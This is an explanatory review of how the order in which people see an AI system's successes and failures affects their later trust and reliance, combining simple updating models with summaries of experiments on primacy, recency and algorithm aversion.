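# How early AI successes and failures shape later reliance

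## What an order effect in reliance is, and how it is tested

An order effect in reliance on AI is a difference in how much people act on a system's answers that is caused only by the order in which they saw it succeed and fail. Suppose two people work through the same 20 practice cases with the same AI system, which gets 16 right and 4 wrong. One person sees the four errors first, and the other sees them last. After the twentieth case, both have seen the same evidence, in which the system was right 80% of the time. If they are otherwise alike but then use the system differently, the order caused the difference.

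The order in which a person sees an AI system's successes and failures is mostly luck once the system is in use, but someone can choose the order during onboarding, the introduction and practice cases a person gets before real use.

Reliance here means acting on the AI's answer, for instance by accepting a diagnosis or letting a suggested correction stand. Trust is an attitude, and it doesn't always match reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 papers, that a person may think little of a system and still have to use it. People over-rely when they accept the AI's wrong answers and under-rely when they reject its right ones. Reliance is calibrated when people rely on the AI as much as its accuracy on that kind of case warrants. This is a looser standard than the "appropriate reliance" of the review's title, which requires people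 to tell right advice from wrong advice case by case. Someone may know that a system is right 80% of the time without being able to tell which of its answers are wrong.

Many systems also show a confidence score, an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. The scores are calibrated if, for example, answers scored 90% are right nine times in ten. Users learn how reliable the scores are as well as the answers, so the order of the system's successes and failures could affect their judgment of either.

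A primacy effect is an order effect in which early cases weigh more in the final judgement than the same cases would have weighed late. A recency effect is the reverse. Persistence, which is easily mistaken for primacy, means that an effect outlasts later evidence, wherever in the sequence its cause came. Suppose a third user sees 20 right answers and no errors. She should end up thinking better of the system than the user who began with four errors, and that difference is a lasting effect of the errors. But the difference would exist even if both users gave every case equal weight. So if an early failure still depresses reliance thirty cases later, its effect has persisted, but showing primacy would require a comparison with someone who saw the same failure late.

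### Three designs

The most direct test gives two groups the same cases in opposite orders. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, had people review 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a label that supposedly came from an image classifier. Nineteen labels were right and 21 were wrong. Some participants saw all the right labels first, and the others saw all the wrong ones first. The analysis included 111 people, some of them novices and some with at least a year of university coursework in entomology. The classifier was simulated, and its 47.5% accuracy was much lower than that of most systems people use in 2026.

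Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, ran a more tightly controlled test. They showed 900 people track records of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure, and attributed the records to an AI model, a human forecaster or dice. They then asked participants whether they would count on the next outcome being a success. Each record also appeared in reverse order, so a participant who saw success, failure, success, failure and then four successes also saw four successes followed by failure, success, failure, success. Because everyone judged both versions, the study could compare the same person's answers to the same outcomes in a different order. The setup is less realistic than actual use, because participants read a finished record and never worked with the forecaster.

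Another design varies the position of a single error in the sequence. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) had 364 people watch a simulated classifier label 14 images. Its one mistake came first, last, at a random place or never, and participants rated their trust once, after the last image. By then, the people who saw the mistake first and those who saw it last had all seen thirteen right labels and one wrong one, so a difference between their ratings is an order effect. Comparisons with people who saw no mistake show only how making a mistake affects trust. The main analysis treated all four timings as one factor, which combined the effect of making a mistake with the effect of its timing, but Freel and colleagues also reran it without the error-free groups.

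Varying when an error occurs can show primacy, provided everyone gives the final judgement at the same point. Some experiments that vary the timing focus on how sharply people react to the error and how soon they recover. *When Algorithms Err* (2023) reports two such experiments, which examine how reliance changes after a substantial error early or late in a person's use of an algorithm. A sharper reaction to the early error does not by itself show primacy, because a person with little experience of a system has more to learn from each case.

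The remaining design, which suits the study of recovery, compares people who experience a period of AI errors with people who experience none. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) used a betting game to track trust after events likely to erode it. They found that a few wrong answers with misleading confidence scores damaged trust, which then recovered very slowly. Slow recovery shows that the effect persists, but this design cannot show primacy unless it adds a group that encounters the same errors late.

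### What the experimenters measure

Nourani and colleagues asked for a trust rating from 1 to 7 after every five images and, at the end, for an estimate of the classifier's accuracy in per cent. Only the estimate can be checked against a correct value. Herold and colleagues used choices similar to bets. They drew one of each participant's choices at random and paid £0.75 if it was correct, which gave participants a reason to choose what they really expected. All of these methods measure opinion, whereas measuring reliance requires a task, an answer from the AI and a decision whether to take it.

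The result can depend on whether a study measures trust or reliance. In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) had 208 people judge 14 legal cases before and after receiving an algorithm's advice. Their trust ratings fell after both early and late errors, but their reliance on the advice fell significantly only after early ones.

Kahr and colleagues asked for a judgement before the advice arrived. This step matters because, without it, agreement with the AI may only mean that both had the same idea. Twenty of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed also ask for a judgement first. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tests the hypothesis that the trust a user reports after one case predicts whether she accepts the AI's advice on the next. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) has separate ratings for trust in the AI's confidence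 score, in its predictions and in its overall capability. A study with a single trust question can't show which of these an early error damaged.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) has the fullest set of measures. Its 240 participants each went through 30 cases, ten in each of three tasks. In each case, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then got outcome feedback, meaning they learned whether the AI had been right, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they thought it was to be right next time. They rated their trust in the AI and their confidence in themselves separately.

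Even these reports are coarse. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed their 7,200 cases in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that the reported belief did not change after feedback in 67% of them. In those cases, people may have learned nothing, or their beliefs may have changed too little for them to bother moving the slider. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the reports could miss a small order effect for the same reason.

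### How much each case counts

A simple updating rule makes the difference between primacy and recency exact. Let b_k be the user's belief, after case k, about the chance that the AI's next answer is right. Let y_k be 1 if the AI was right on case k and 0 if it was wrong. Then

b_k = b_(k-1) + r_k (y_k - b_(k-1))

The bracket holds the gap between what happened and what the user expected. The learning rate r_k, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of that gap by which she revises her belief. With a belief of 0.5 and a rate of 0.2, a right answer takes her to 0.6 and a wrong one to 0.4. (The belief-adjustment model, which psychologists use for order effects in general, is a more elaborate relative of this rule.)

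Now take some case j and ask how much it still counts at the end. It enters the belief with weight r_j. Each later case then takes a share of the belief for itself and shrinks everything already there, so that after n cases the weight of case j is

w_j = r_j × (1 - r_(j+1)) × (1 - r_(j+2)) × ... × (1 - r_n)

The immediate reaction to an error depends on the rate r_j and on what the user expected. The error's final weight also depends on every later rate, so a study of immediate reactions can't settle a question about primacy.

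There is one family of learning rates for which order drops out. Set r_k = 1/(S + k), where S is a positive constant. Then 1 - r_k = (S + k - 1)/(S + k), and when we multiply these fractions together each denominator cancels the next numerator. What is left is w_j = 1/(S + n), the same for every case. The final belief becomes

(S p0 + c)/(S + c + f)

where p0 is the belief before the first case, c is the number of cases the AI got right and f the number it got wrong. S says how firmly the user held her starting belief, in units of cases: with S = 2 it counts for as much as two observations. Statisticians call this the Beta-Bernoulli rule. It is the Bayesian way to learn an unknown success rate, and Biswas and colleagues use it as their benchmark in both papers. Only the totals c and f appear in it, so the order of the cases makes no difference. This does assume that the AI's accuracy stays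 put. If the developer may have replaced the model halfway through, a sensible user would give the later cases more weight.

To estimate S, Biswas and colleagues asked participants before each task what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. Under the Beta-Bernoulli rule, the difference between the two replies is 1/(S + 1). A person who would go from 50% to 67% or to 33% has an S of about 2, and one who would only go to 55% or 45% has an S of 9. People do not always give coherent replies to such questions. In the reanalysis, Biswas and colleagues could use the replies for 440 of the 720 combinations of participant and task, and they assumed S = 10 for another 216.

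The two users from the beginning both start from a belief of 0.5, and the true accuracy over the 20 cases is 0.80. The table gives their final beliefs under three learning rates, and the shares of each belief that come from the first four cases and from the last four.

| Learning rate | Final belief, errors first | Final belief, errors last | Weight of first four cases | Weight of last four cases |
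|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls fast: r_k = 0.5 × 0.8^(k-1) | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Constant: r_k = 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Equal weighting: r_k = 1/(2 + k) | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

With the fast-falling rate, the user has nearly stopped learning by the time the late cases arrive, so four errors at the start lower the final belief far more than four at the end. With the constant rate, the early cases lose influence as later ones arrive. Equal weighting ends at 17/22, or 0.77, in both orders. This is slightly below 0.80 because the starting belief of 0.5 counts as two of the 22 cases.

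A falling learning rate produces primacy only if it falls fast enough. A case outweighs the next one exactly when 1/r, where r is the learning rate, grows by more than 1 between them. Under equal weighting, the rate falls from 1/3 on the first case to 1/22 on the last, and 1/r grows by exactly 1 each time. With the fast-falling rate in the table, 1/r first grows by more than 1 between the fifth and sixth cases, so the fifth case carries the most weight. "First impressions" in this model therefore means the first handful of cases, and the very first one has no special status.

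The example also shows how an experiment can seem to find primacy where there is none. The user who weighs all cases equally ends with a belief of 0.77 in either order, but her average over the session is 0.54 when the errors come first and 0.87 when they come last, because early errors leave her with a low opinion for longer. One of the main results in Nourani and colleagues is an average of eight trust ratings across the session. A learner with no order bias would also have a higher average after seeing the right labels first. The change from first to last rating has the same weakness. Participants' estimates of accuracy are a much better test because everyone gave them after seeing all 40 images.

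Whether an order effect on belief changes reliance depends on how well the user expects to do alone. Suppose a user hands a case to the AI whenever she thinks it is more likely to be right than she is, and she expects to get 75% of such cases right herself. If her learning rate falls fast, early errors leave her estimate of the AI's accuracy at 0.68, so she does every case herself. This is under-reliance, because the AI is right 80% of the time. Late errors leave her estimate at 0.93, so she hands over every case. A less confident user, who expects to get only 60% right, hands over every case in both orders. The order of errors affects both users' beliefs equally but changes only the first user's reliance. An experiment may therefore find no order effect in reliance because its participants were far from the point of switching.

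Each row of the table matches one of the three views on how people learn about AI systems. If first impressions last, the user who saw the errors first should end up relying less on the system than the user who saw them later, as in the top row. If the latest errors count most, she should end up relying on it more, as in the constant-rate row. If users are mostly learning sensibly, the two users should end up relying on it about equally, however much their reliance differed along the way.

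## The view that first impressions last

The idea that first impressions last is much older than AI. For *Forming Impressions of Personality* (1946), the psychologist Solomon Asch read students a list of words describing a person: intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious. Another group heard the same words in reverse order. Students who heard "intelligent" first tended to picture an able person with some faults, while those who heard "envious" first pictured someone whose difficulties hindered his abilities. Only the order of the words differed, so this is a primacy effect in the strict sense. Norman Anderson and Alfred Barrios also reported primacy effects in personality impressions in 1961.

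Asch thought that the first words describing a person shape how listeners interpret the later ones. For example, "critical" suggests good judgement in someone intelligent but malice in someone envious. This explanation applies only when people can interpret the evidence in more than one way, so it fits AI use most closely when users get no outcome feedback. A user who learns after every case whether the AI was right has little left to interpret. If she has to judge the answers herself, she may take the same odd answer for an insight when the system has done well so far, and for another blunder when it has done badly.

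*Investigating the Importance of First Impressions and Explainable AI* (Nourani, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) draws on this research to predict that people who saw an AI system's weaknesses early would rely on it less. It also cites an experiment by Xu and Howard in which people trusted a robot more if it gave correct advice at the beginning.

Belief perseverance is a related phenomenon in which people keep a belief after losing the evidence for it. In a 1975 experiment by Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard, students tried to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones and received made-up scores. Even after the experimenters told them the scores were made up, students with good scores rated their own ability higher than students with bad ones did. An AI user would show the same effect if she stayed wary after learning that the developer had repaired the fault behind the early errors.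 The experiment shows persistence but not primacy, because nobody got the same feedback late. It suggests that an impression might persist because people who have explained an outcome to themselves ("I'm good at reading people") may keep the explanation after learning that the outcome was false.

### Why later evidence might count for less

Confirmation bias is the tendency to give more weight to evidence that agrees with one's beliefs than to evidence against them. A user with this bias who saw an AI make four errors at the start would discount its later successes, so her bad first impression would last.

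A small change to the equal-weighting rule shows how strong the bias must be for first impressions to last. In this example, a user starts with a belief of 0.5 and S = 2, and a case counts only half when it contradicts her current leaning. She leans towards the AI when her belief is above 0.5 and against it when it is below. After 20 cases, 16 right and 4 wrong, her belief is 0.72 if the errors come first and 0.85 if they come last. An unbiased user ends at 0.77 in either order. If contradicting cases count only a quarter, the biased user ends at 0.50 when the errors come first and 0.89 when they come last.

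On this model, a bad first impression can become permanent only if the user's bias against the AI is severe. Suppose the AI continues to be right four times in five, and a user who has turned against it counts each error in full but discounts each success. If she gives successes half weight, four of them count as two and outweigh the one error that comes with them, so her belief climbs back above 0.5. If she gives them less than a quarter of their weight, the error outweighs the four successes, and her belief can stay below 0.5 permanently.

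Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, measured a bias of this sort in people learning from an AI system's explanations. In one of their two experiments, 153 experts from the German real estate industry estimated how much features such as a balcony or the share of Green voters in the district add to the price of an apartment. Some then saw an AI system's price predictions with explanations that gave each feature's contribution in euros. Afterwards everyone estimated the contributions again without help. The experts who saw explanations moved their estimates towards them, and moved further when an explanation matched their earlier opinion about whether the feature raised or lowered the price. When experts had been confident of that opinion, a conflicting explanation shifted their estimates about a third as much as a confirming one.

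A weight of one third is a stronger bias than a weight of one half, but weaker than the one quarter at which a user gets stuck. The comparison is rough, since opinions about balconies may not behave like opinions about an AI system. Another result is a problem for the view that first impressions last. Bauer and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of confirming and conflicting explanations when the experts had little confidence in their opinion. An opinion of an AI system based on four cases is presumably tentative too, so a user may revise it fairly evenly. The bias should be stronger in someone who already has a firm opinion of AI, but then her early cases did not create the lasting impression.

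In the other experiment, Bauer and colleagues had 607 laypeople decide whether to invest with strangers on the basis of ten traits, first alone, then with an AI system's predictions, and then alone again. At first, participants gave the most weight to how agreeable a stranger was. Some of them later saw explanations alongside the predictions, indicating that agreeableness hardly affected the system's predictions. These participants gave the trait 45% less weight while they could see the explanations, but returned to their old weighting once they no longer saw them.

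Participants had also been wary of very competitive strangers from the start. Here the explanations matched this view, and their effect lasted. In the last stage, people who had seen explanations invested with 45% of the most competitive strangers, compared with 55% among people who had seen only predictions. The group that had seen explanations also made worse decisions about these strangers, choosing the more profitable option 52% of the time, compared with 57% for the other group. Bauer and colleagues conclude that misconceptions can persist and even accumulate.

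These beliefs all concern strangers and apartments rather than the AI. Only one question in the first experiment concerned the AI's reliability, and participants with and without explanations expected its predictions to be about equally accurate (72% and 71%). Bauer and colleagues also did not vary the order of good and bad predictions or give feedback between decisions. Their results make it plausible that confirmation bias causes first impressions of an AI system to last, but do not show that it does.

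A bad impression can also last without any bias if the user avoids the system. If she stops consulting it after four early errors, she never sees the sixteen right answers that follow, so her opinion doesn't change. A user with a good impression keeps relying on the system, so she encounters its later errors and will correct her opinion if she notices them. Early failures could therefore have longer-lasting effects than early successes. An experiment that shows every participant every case prevents this avoidance, so it may understate how long an early failure matters to people who can stop using the system.

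### Early errors and late errors

The best-known evidence that first impressions of algorithms last comes from two experiments by Antino Kim, Mochen Yang and Jingjing Zhang, reported in *When Algorithms Err*. A substantial error soon after people started using a predictive algorithm caused a large and persistent fall in their reliance on it. An error after extended use caused a smaller, temporary fall. The legal-advice experiment by Kahr, Rooks and colleagues also supports this view, since reliance fell significantly only after early errors.

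An early error can seem to have a more lasting effect than a late one even on a user who weighs all cases equally. Suppose she starts from 0.5 with S = 2, and the AI makes one error in 20 cases. An error on the second case lowers her belief from 0.67 to 0.50, while an error on the twentieth lowers it only from 0.95 to 0.91. Compared with that of a user who has seen no errors, her belief is 0.25 lower right after the early error and still 0.05 lower after the 18th case, a larger gap than the late error ever causes. An experiment too small to detect gaps below 0.05 would find a long effect of the early error and no effect of the late one, although her belief ends at 0.91 in both orders.

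Equal weighting explains the effect of the late error less well. It predicts a gap that is small from the start and closes slowly, but Kim, Yang and Zhang found that reliance fell and then recovered. The recovery fits the idea that experienced users return to a settled opinion. The most informative comparison would be between the two groups' reliance at the same late point, after equal numbers of successes and errors.

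In *When Algorithms Err*, the timing of errors no longer had a significant effect when users had more control over how to use the algorithm's predictions. One possible reason is that people with more control can respond to a small difference in belief about the algorithm by relying on its predictions slightly less, rather than switching entirely to their own judgement. If that is right, the order of errors matters most for systems that offer an all-or-nothing choice. A person who edits an AI's draft, or asks again when an answer looks wrong, has a good deal of control, so the result for early errors may not carry over to the chat assistants of 2026.

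### Do people punish algorithms more than humans?

People who write about early errors often cite algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer a human forecaster to a better algorithm. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) traced it to seeing the algorithm make mistakes. In the first of their five studies, 361 people played an admissions officer predicting how well business students would do. Some first saw a statistical model's forecasts for 15 applicants next to the true results. All then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would decide their bonus for ten further applicants, with no option to mix the two. Across the studies, people who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who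 makes the same mistake.

If newcomers expect a machine to be nearly perfect, this would help explain a severe reaction to an early error. But the experiment did not test whether the order of errors matters. The computer drew the 15 applicants at random for each participant, and the experiment compared participants who saw the model perform with those who did not.

*Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, 2023) tested how people respond to advice that starts with a severe error. Its 87 participants managed flood defences along a river and made ten forecasts of the water level. After each initial forecast, they saw advice and could revise their answer. The experimenters attributed the advice to an algorithm for some participants and to a human expert for others. The first piece of advice was so bad that following it cost 30% of a participant's initial budget,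 while the other nine were good.

After the bad advice, people did not turn away from the algorithm more sharply than from the expert, and their use of the algorithm's advice then rose more than their use of the expert's. On average they moved 40% of the way from their own forecast to the algorithm's, and 31% of the way to the expert's. So a serious failure on the first case did not stop people from coming to rely on the algorithm within ten rounds. Leffrang and colleagues had no group that received the bad advice late, so there could still have been some primacy effect. But the experiment is evidence against the idea that a bad start with an algorithm is hard to undo. Participants learned the true water level after every round and could follow the advice as far as they liked, which probably made it easier for them to come to rely on it.

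Other work also suggests that the special penalty for machines is less general than it looked in 2015. In *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, Lin analyzed 221,000 decisions about insulin doses and found that people lost confidence faster in themselves than in an algorithm. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) presented algorithms as the conventional choice, and participants' recommendations for future use were then biased against humans who made errors. If people are harder on whichever decision-maker seems unusual, the penalty should shrink as AI advice becomes ordinary.

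Reliance also depends on the kind of mistake. In four experiments, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman found that people rely less on an algorithm after seeing it make blatant mistakes, meaning ones that even people with little expertise confidently recognise. An early error can hardly create a bad first impression if nobody recognises it.

### The cooking-video experiment

Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, varied whether users saw an AI system's strengths or weaknesses first, in a task closer to real use than labelling insects. The system was a working model trained on annotated cooking videos to recognise actions, objects and places. Users picked a term from each of three menus, such as "peel", "onion" and "any location", and the system sorted 30 videos into matches and non-matches. Users could also watch any of the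 videos themselves.

The participants were university students, who each received nine kitchen policies, such as a rule against using pineapples on more than three days a week, and used the tool to check whether the kitchen staff had followed them. Four policies involved things that the model recognised reliably, and four involved things that it got wrong or missed. The ninth, an attention check, stayed in the middle of the list. The list began with the model's strengths for half of the students and with its weaknesses for the rest. Students could skip around, but to control the order, the experimenters relied on them to work down the list from the top, as people had in pilot tests.

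Within each order, about half of the students also saw explanations when they opened a video. The explanations marked the segments the model had based its answer on, listed the combinations of action, object and place it had detected, and showed its confidence in each component as a bar. The analysis covered 110 students, with 26 to 29 in each of the four groups.

The table gives the effects of order. F is the ratio of the variation between groups to the variation within them, and here values above about 3.9 are significant at the 5% level.

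| Measure | Students who saw weaknesses first | F |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers about the policies | Fewer | 6.55 |
| Estimated accuracy on the model's strengths | Underestimated more | 6.24 |
| Confidence in those estimates | Lower | 3.94 |
| Reported use of explanations | Lower | 4.76 |
| Estimated accuracy on the model's weaknesses | No significant difference | |
| Predictions of the model's output | No significant difference | |
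| Number of queries | No significant difference | |
| Time on the task | No significant difference | |

Nourani and colleagues attribute these results to first impressions. In their interpretation, students who saw the system's strengths first came to trust it and made more mistakes because of automation bias (favouring a machine's output over evidence that contradicts it). Those who saw its weaknesses first relied more on themselves, made fewer mistakes, and never recognised what the system did well. The effects are modest. Order accounts for about 6% of the variation in wrong answers after setting aside the effect of explanations, and for a similar share of the variation in the estimates for strengths.

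The result for wrong answers is weaker evidence of primacy than it looks. Like trust ratings averaged over a session, it reflects what students thought during the session, before they had all seen the same things. A rough calculation can treat each policy as a single success or failure and assume a user who weighs all cases equally, again with S = 2. Her belief just before each weak policy averages 0.68 if the strengths came first and 0.32 if the weaknesses came first. She would therefore be more easily misled when the strengths came first, although her belief ends at 0.5 in both orders. Tiredness could also produce this result, since the students who began with the strengths did the difficult policies last.

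A wrong answer is also not a direct measure of reliance, because a student may have picked the wrong query or watched the right video carelessly. The number of queries is the experiment's closest measure of use, and it did not change with order. It is still ambiguous, because a suspicious user may run extra queries to check the system.

The remaining evidence is the students' own reports that they used the explanations less after a bad start. The statistical test of this result treated each student's ratings of three kinds of explanation as separate observations, turning 54 students into 162 data points. One person's ratings tend to resemble each other, so the evidence is probably weaker than the F value of 4.76 suggests. If the difference is real, it would be a small case of avoidance, in which students who distrusted the system looked less at material that might have changed their minds.

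The accuracy estimates are the experiment's best evidence of primacy, because students gave them after finishing all the policies. They estimated how accurately the model detected particular items, such as carrots, which it recognised well, and pineapples, which it did not. The model was more than 92% accurate on each of its strong items, according to the 2020 report by Nourani and colleagues. Students who saw the weaknesses first had seen these strong items most recently, yet they underestimated the model's accuracy on them more than students who saw the strengths first. If the latest cases had counted most, they should have underestimated it less.

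Even here, the two groups' cases were only loosely the same. Both groups had the same policies, but each student chose her own queries and which videos to open, so the groups may have seen different outputs. This freedom made the kitchen task more realistic, but it also meant that a student who distrusted the tool could explore its strengths less thoroughly and then underestimate them for lack of evidence. That would still be a lasting effect of a bad start, but it would come from what she chose to look at rather than how she weighed it.

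The students who began with the strengths did not significantly overestimate the weaknesses, as they should have if a first impression affects every later judgement. Nourani and colleagues suspect that students failed to notice many of the weaknesses. When the tool wrongly left a video out of its matches, a student could find the error only by searching the longer list of videos that supposedly did not match.

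Each student also made twelve predictions about how the tool would sort particular video frames. They were right about 60% of the time, with or without explanations, compared with 50% for guessing. Order made no significant difference to their accuracy. This counts a little against the view, because a first impression that shaped students' understanding of the system ought to affect their predictions of its behaviour. But the students did barely better than chance, so any effect of order would have been hard to detect.

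Explanations did not remove the order effect, and the experiment gave no evidence that they reduced it. With fewer than 30 students in each group, however, it could easily have missed a moderate reduction. The explanations included the model's confidence in each component, so showing confidence scores did not clearly help either. Students with explanations made about as many mistakes as those without. Explanations made students more confident in their own predictions, although those predictions were no more accurate.

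This experiment appears in three publications, so it counts as one study. The 2020 report gives the same F values for the main results as the 2021 paper. It lists 114 participants, but its statistics fit the 110 students in the 2021 paper. *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment again and adds a conceptual model of how users' past experience affects their work with AI. The insect-label study by Nourani, King and Ragan is a separate experiment, in which the effect of first impressions depended on whether participants knew the subject.

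The students checked the policies in about 20 minutes and answered questions about the system in the same session. An underestimate at the end of that session had persisted through good results on four policies. An experiment would have to bring people back to test whether it would also persist overnight, or through a week in which the tool kept finding the right videos.

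## The view that the latest errors count most

If people judge an AI system mainly by its latest behaviour, a week of good results should repair a bad start, and a bad answer at the end of a good week should do more harm than the same answer on the first day. Only the second prediction is specific to this view. Users who weigh all cases equally also think better of a system as its successes accumulate, so recovery from an early failure does not by itself show a recency effect.

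Recent errors may count most because they are easier to remember. Leffrang and colleagues gave participants one piece of very bad advice, then nine pieces of good advice. They expected people to recover from the bad advice partly because of the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. An error from last month is harder to recall than this morning's correct answers, so it should influence people less. Forgetting should matter much less in a twenty-minute session, but experimenters have found recency effects there too.

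### The belief-adjustment model

The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn offered an explanation that does not depend on forgetting. In their belief-adjustment model (1992), a person starts from her current belief and adjusts it for each new piece of evidence:

new belief = old belief + weight × (strength of the evidence - reference point)

For evidence that counts plainly for or against something, the reference point is 0 and the strength s runs from -1 to 1. The weight depends on what the person already believes. If b is her belief before the case, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

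after a failure (s below 0): new belief = b + b × s

after a success (s above 0): new belief = b + (1 - b) × s

The full model also multiplies each weight by a constant for how sensitive the person is to bad or good news. These equations set that constant to 1.

A failure therefore lowers a user's opinion of a system more when that opinion is high, and a success raises it more when it is low. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) describes this as a contrast or surprise effect. Suppose a user starts from 0.5 and sees one success of strength 0.5 and one failure of strength -0.5.

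| Order | Start | After the first case | After the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, then failure | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Failure, then success | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

The failure lowers her belief by 0.375 when it follows the success, but by only 0.25 when it comes first. Her final belief is 0.25 lower when the failure comes last than when it comes first, which is a recency effect.

This effect grows with the seriousness of the failure. With a success of strength p and a failure of strength -q, her belief ends at (1 - q)(b + p(1 - b)) if the failure comes last and at b(1 - q) + p(1 - b(1 - q)) if it comes first. The difference is p × q, whatever her starting belief b, so a trivial error produces almost no order effect. If both cases are successes, order makes no difference, because each one shrinks her remaining doubt by a fixed share. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision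 Process* (1990) notes the same prediction for auditors whose evidence all points one way.

*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested the model on mixed evidence. People showed recency, especially when the pieces of evidence were further apart in value. Training in the task did not eliminate it.

When all successes and failures have the same strength, these equations are equivalent to a constant learning rate. The model also gives a reason people might learn that way and can treat some errors as worse than others.

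*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) reports an experiment similar to the two-case example. Its 723 participants judged whether five sticks were longer or shorter than five inches on average. Two contestants with opposite financial interests in the answer each revealed one stick, and participants gave their opinion after each stick. When the two sticks were equally strong evidence for opposite answers, participants leaned towards the answer the second stick supported.

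### Judging as you go and judging at the end

In the model, someone who gives a judgement only at the end starts from the first evidence and adjusts once for everything that followed. If that adjustment is too small, the early evidence keeps too much influence. In the two-case example, suppose the second case has a strength of only 0.2 in either direction. Her belief ends at 0.60 if the success came first and at 0.40 if the failure did, which is a primacy effect.

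Hogarth and Einhorn expected this in short, simple tasks. They thought recency would return in complex tasks, even when people report only once, because people find it too hard to hold everything in mind and so they revise as they go. They also expected attention to decline over a long series, which favours primacy. The model can accommodate a wide range of results, so experimenters can really test it only by fixing the conditions in advance.

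Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, tested order effects with a criminal case. They gave 159 people four pieces each of prosecution and defence evidence, and varied which side came last. Among people who estimated the probability of guilt after every piece, the average final estimate was 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did. People who gave estimates only after each set of four showed no significant order effect. In a second study, 93 people judged the first set piece by piece and the second set as a whole, and again order made no significant difference.

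These results contradict the prediction that complex tasks cause recency regardless of how people respond. They support the idea that recency comes from judging each piece of evidence separately. Participants who judged the pieces separately also came close to following Bayes' rule at each step, given their own estimates of how likely each piece would be if the defendant were guilty or innocent. Bayes' rule produces no order effect if the strength of the evidence stays fixed, so the order probably changed how strong each piece seemed, although many small departures from the rule could also have added up to the effect.

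People judge piece by piece when they accept or reject an AI system's answers one at a time, and at the end when they decide after a month whether to renew a subscription. If Qiao and Lagnado's results carry over, the latest error could affect whether people rely on the next answer without much affecting whether they renew. Biswas and colleagues, who apply the model to work with AI, also cite an experiment by Schreiner and colleagues in which people judging evidence in sequence often gave the latest outcome the most weight.

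### One false alarm in fourteen images

Freel and colleagues' image-classifier experiment tests this view directly by varying the position of a single mistake. Participants played either a military operator looking for security risks or a moderator protecting teenagers on social media. They said whether they agreed with each label, then saw the correct one. They rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 5. The mistake was always a false alarm, in which the classifier flagged something harmless as dangerous. In a preliminary study, 117 people had rated possible false alarms as severe or not.

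| Position of the false alarm | Mean trust, severe condition | Mean trust, mild condition |
|---|---|---|
| First image | 2.98 | 3.24 |
| Random position | 3.05 | 3.27 |
| Last image | 2.72 | 3.30 |
| No false alarm | 3.40 | 3.26 |

Across both levels of severity, mean trust was 3.11 when the mistake came first and 3.01 when it came last. This gap of 0.10 is smaller than the 0.14 gap between the two groups in the bottom row. Those groups saw no mistake, so severity could not have affected their trust, and their difference was probably due to chance.

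Severe errors account for the whole gap, roughly as the belief-adjustment model predicts. In that model, after 13 successes of strength p and one failure of strength -q, belief is lower by q × (1 - (1 - p)^13) if the failure came last rather than first. With p = 0.1, the difference is about three quarters of q. A false alarm that removes 40% of a user's belief would produce a gap of 0.30 between the two orders, and one that removes 5% would produce a gap of 0.04.

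But the statistical evidence for the pattern is weak. The key comparison is between a severe error first (2.98) and a severe error last (2.72). If the groups were equal in size, the difference is about two standard errors, which is borderline for a single planned comparison. It is not among the significant contrasts that Freel and colleagues list after correcting for multiple comparisons. Those contrasts compare a severe late error in the military scenario with mild errors or no error, so they show that a severe late error does harm, but not that it does more harm than a severe early one.

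The evidence for an effect of timing was strong in the main analysis (p < 0.001). Excluding the error-free groups weakened the evidence for both this effect (p = 0.047) and the interaction between timing and severity (p = 0.08).

Even the weaker result for timing may apply to only part of the sample. Mean trust was 3.03 across the severe conditions and 3.27 across the mild ones. With groups of equal size, that difference should give an F of about 14, but the published value is 4.28, probably because the software tested each factor within a single category of the others. The test of timing would then cover only severe errors in the military scenario. This would fit the contrasts, none of which was significant in the social media scenario.

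Participants' comments also differed between the scenarios. In the social media scenario, one person who saw a severe error first came to think of the classifier as a "surprisingly really good AI tool". In the military scenario, people who saw a severe error first tended to stay wary despite the 13 correct labels that followed, which is more like a lasting first impression than a recency effect.

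Participants also rated their trust straight after the final image, when a late error was seconds old, so the experiment can't show whether that error would still count for more the next day. It also didn't measure reliance after a late error, because people who saw the error last had no more labels to accept or reject.

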